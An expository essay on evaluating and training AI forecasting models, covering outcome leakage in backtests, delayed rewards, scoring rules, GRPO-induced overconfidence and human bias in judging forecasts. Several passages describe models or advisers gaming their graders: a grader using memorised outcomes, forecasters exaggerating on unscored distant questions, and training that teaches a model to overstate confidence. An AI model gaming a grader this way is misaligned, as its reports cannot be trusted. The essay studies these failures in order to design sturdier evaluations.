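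Writing new questions and waiting for them to resolve takes months. It is faster to backtest, which means having a model forecast old questions, or grade forecasts on them, as if the outcomes were still unknown. But an audit of a model grader is especially vulnerable to the grader already knowing the outcomes. If it learned in training that a bill passed, it can give high marks to every forecast above 50%, and its grades will correlate strongly with the forecasts' accuracy scores.

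Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which outcomes leak into a backtest:

- The choice of questions can reveal the answer. Asked in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, a model that knows the question has already resolved can deduce that she did not, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. In one published set of old questions, at least 10% were trivial for this reason.
- Search engines return later information despite date limits. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 gave prominent results about American politics, although the date became politically famous only in 2021.
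- A model may know about events after its official training cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 described a presidential meeting of November 2023 when a prompt told it that its cutoff was later. Paleka and colleagues caution that it could have guessed the date from earlier reports.

The safest grader for a backtest is a model without web access that was released before the questions resolved. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that instructing a newer model to ignore later information fails, because models can't reliably identify which information is too recent. The paper instead splits the rationale into single claims and checks when each one could first have been known. This check requires the rationale, which is another reason to keep rationales even when they don't count towards the grade.

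A small leak of the outcome can have a large effect on scores. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would forecast 65% for an event that happened, and a faint memory moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 82.5%. Its Brier score improves from 0.1225 to 0.0306, which is 75% of the improvement it would get from knowing the answer. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that in general, a memory that moves the forecast a fraction *v* of the way to the outcome reduces the Brier score by a fraction *v*(2 − *v*).

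Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual test for leakage doesn't work. Developers compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and suspect leakage if it did better on the older ones. The researchers tested five leading models using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, because their knowledge was more out of date for the later ones.

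An auditor therefore needs outside information. Since knowledge goes out of date gradually, a sudden jump in error at a known cutoff suggests leakage. The auditor can also check whether the model's error changes over time by the same amount as that of a similar model that can't have seen any of the outcomes.

### Provisional grades and delayed rewards

Forecasters have less to gain from impressing the grader if they know that an interim grade is provisional. One way to make it provisional is to base part of the reward on the grade now and the rest on the Brier score when the question resolves. Holding back half of every reward has the same effect as scoring half of the forecasts on outcomes. Under the earlier grader with a confidence bonus, it lowers the best report for a 65% event from 80% to 72.5%.

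This assumes that the adviser cares as much about later rewards as about immediate ones. If the adviser values money paid at resolution half as much as money paid now, the outcome makes up a third of the incentive instead of half, and the best report rises to 75%. The organiser would have to hold back two thirds of the reward to bring the best report back to 72.5%. For a question that resolves in 2040, the adviser may ignore the delayed part.

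*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system that delays the whole reward until the outcomes are known. Every evening, the system gave a model up to 500 questions that were due to resolve the next day. The model searched the web and gave a probability for each question, and the system stored everything the model had done. The following evening, the system looked up the outcomes, calculated the Brier scores and updated the model. After eight days, three small open models were generally more accurate and better calibrated on a common set of 500 questions. They could consult prediction markets, so they may partly have learned to find and copy market prices.

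On average, the system could not find outcomes for 35.65% of the questions on schedule, and it discarded those questions. This can bias the training if one answer takes longer to confirm than the other. Suppose 40 of 100 events happen, and the 36 discarded questions are all about events that did not. Then 62.5% of the remaining 64 questions have yes answers, and a model trained on them will learn to overestimate how often events happen. An organiser who audits graders only on the questions that have already resolved has the same problem. Keeping late questions and adding their scores when the outcomes arrive would avoid it.

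Mixing in questions that resolve early gives the organiser some feedback within weeks. But advisers can see the deadlines, so they could be honest on the early questions and exaggerate on the distant ones, where only the grader's opinion counts for now. The organiser can reduce this risk by choosing early questions that are steps towards the distant one. If A's forecast for the bill depends on the opposition leader resigning in April, then in May the organiser can score the probability A gave to the resignation. A can then exaggerate about the bill only by contradicting the forecasts A gave on the early questions or by exaggerating on the steps that nobody can score yet.

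### From short horizons to long ones

An organiser who relies on questions that resolve early assumes that people who forecast well over weeks also forecast well over years. Superforecasters stayed ahead of ordinary forecasters even on events 300 days away, which gives the assumption some support within a single year. There is very little evidence over decades, because few such forecasts have resolved.

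Some habits that work over a few weeks will fail over longer periods. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced a plan, questions about whether it would happen within three months almost always resolved no, because such institutions move slowly. A forecaster could do well on these questions by always giving a low probability. But suppose a reform has a constant 5% chance of passing each quarter. Its chance of passing within ten years is

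1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

A forecaster who still says 5% would have an expected Brier score of 0.79. Doing well on short questions mostly requires knowing how slowly things change, but long questions also require working out how small chances add up.

Training has a similar limitation. A developer who trains a model on old events in random order may teach it who won an election before asking it who would win the primaries. Sorting the events by date avoids this, but as Paleka and colleagues note, the model then learns to forecast only a short way ahead. By the time it reaches the questions for July, it has already learned what happened in June.

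Checking whether long-range forecasts agree with each other is a partial test, since consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model on outcomes from the news and then asked it about events up to 2028. Its forecasts improved by 44% on a measure of how much a bettor could profit from their contradictions.

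### Training forecasters on outcomes alone

A developer with thousands of resolved questions can train a forecaster on their outcomes, without any interim grades. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model judging a forecast rereads the same information the forecaster had and may share the forecaster's mistakes. The outcome adds information that neither could have had before the question resolved.

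The table compares three of these forecasters. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, after sorting the forecasts into ten groups by probability.

| Study | Reward | Test questions | Brier score after training | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | Brier score | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.190 | 0.089, 0.062 |
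| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Logarithmic score | 293 from Metaculus | 0.179 | 0.218, 0.104 |
| Afifi and colleagues, 2026 | Brier score | 265 from Polymarket | 0.254 | 0.185, 0.128 |

The Brier scores can't be compared between rows, because the questions differ in difficulty.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket and automatically generated ones. They gave it news headlines from before each forecast date and showed it each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes would have let it memorise the outcomes. The median of seven forecasts by the trained model scored 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model, 0.202 for OpenAI's larger o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

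The study also found that a proper score can still produce an overconfident model if the training method distorts it. The standard method, GRPO, has a model write several forecasts for the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes one forecast of 90% and one of 65% for an event with a true chance of 65%. Dividing by the standard deviation turns every result into a plain win or loss, +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the other, so a heavy loss counts no more than a narrow win. The 90% forecast wins 65% of the time, so its average reward is

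0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × (−1) = +0.30

and the model learns to exaggerate. This is the same mistake as judging A and B by who wins more often. Without safeguards, 39.3% of the forecasts from the model trained this way were below 10% or above 90%. When the researchers left out the division, only 7.9% were.

The larger training runs still included some interim judgment. To stop the models producing gibberish, they used a scorer that penalised nonsense and missing explanations and could add a bonus for the quality of the explanation. Such a bonus could bring back the incentive to write persuasively, so a developer should keep it small or reward only the presence of an explanation.

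In their 2026 study, Turtel and colleagues used the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes extreme errors more. Someone who says 99% instead of 90% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98 instead of 0.81, while the logarithmic score doubles from −2.3 to −4.6. After training on 5,120 questions that a program had generated from news, a model with 32 billion parameters improved its Brier score on the Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. A model seven times as large scored 0.211 without this training.

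Chandak and colleagues used questions without a fixed list of answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. Their model gives an answer and a probability *q* that it is right. One reward they tested, a version of the Brier score, is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being right is *c*, the model does best by reporting *q* = *c*, which gives an expected reward of *c*². A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.01, and the model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

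Chandak and colleagues solved this by adding 1 point for a right answer. The extra point doesn't depend on *q*, so an honest probability still scores best on average, but the 10% guess is now worth 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, and accuracy rose. Rewarding right answers alone led to poor calibration. The researchers also had to clean their data carefully, because more than 40% of the questions selected from news articles contained the answer. Training on questions that leaked the answer made the model worse at forecasting.

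In these studies, the developers or a retrieval program chose the information for the model. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model search for itself during training, behind filters that blocked later information and prediction markets. Its calibration error fell by 31%, and it made fewer searches. The researchers emphasise that it scored better than Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 (lower is better). But if the two models' scores typically differed by 0.1 on a question, the standard error over 265 questions would be about 0.006, three times the lead. Both models also did worse than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. The questions were hard, because the researchers had removed those on which the market was nearly certain, but the market still scored 0.189.

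### People misjudge outcomes too

Knowing the outcome doesn't guarantee a fair grade. Psychologists told 164 people about two pundits who had forecast an election. One predicted that Smith would win by 9 points, and the other that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3. The first pundit was wrong by 6 points and the second by 4, but people preferred the first, who had picked the winner. In a second experiment, with 443 people and basketball scores, this preference was weaker for forecasts of half-time scores, since being ahead matters less at half-time.

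When two forecasters are on opposite sides of 50% on a yes-or-no question, the one on the right side always has the better Brier score. Over several questions, the forecaster who is right more often can have the worse average score. Suppose eight of ten events happen. One forecaster gave all ten 99%, so she was right eight times, and her average Brier score is 0.196. Another gave 80% to nine of them and 45% to one that happened. He was right only seven times, but his average is 0.186, which is better because lower scores are better. A client who counts correct calls will pick the wrong forecaster, so the organiser should calculate the scores by formula and show clients the averages.

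A client usually looks at past results to decide whom to trust next. In a simulated tournament built from professional forecasts of American football games, the forecasters who had picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next winner than those whose predicted margin had been closer. Preferring the person who picked the winner is still reasonable if the contest is over and only the winner matters.
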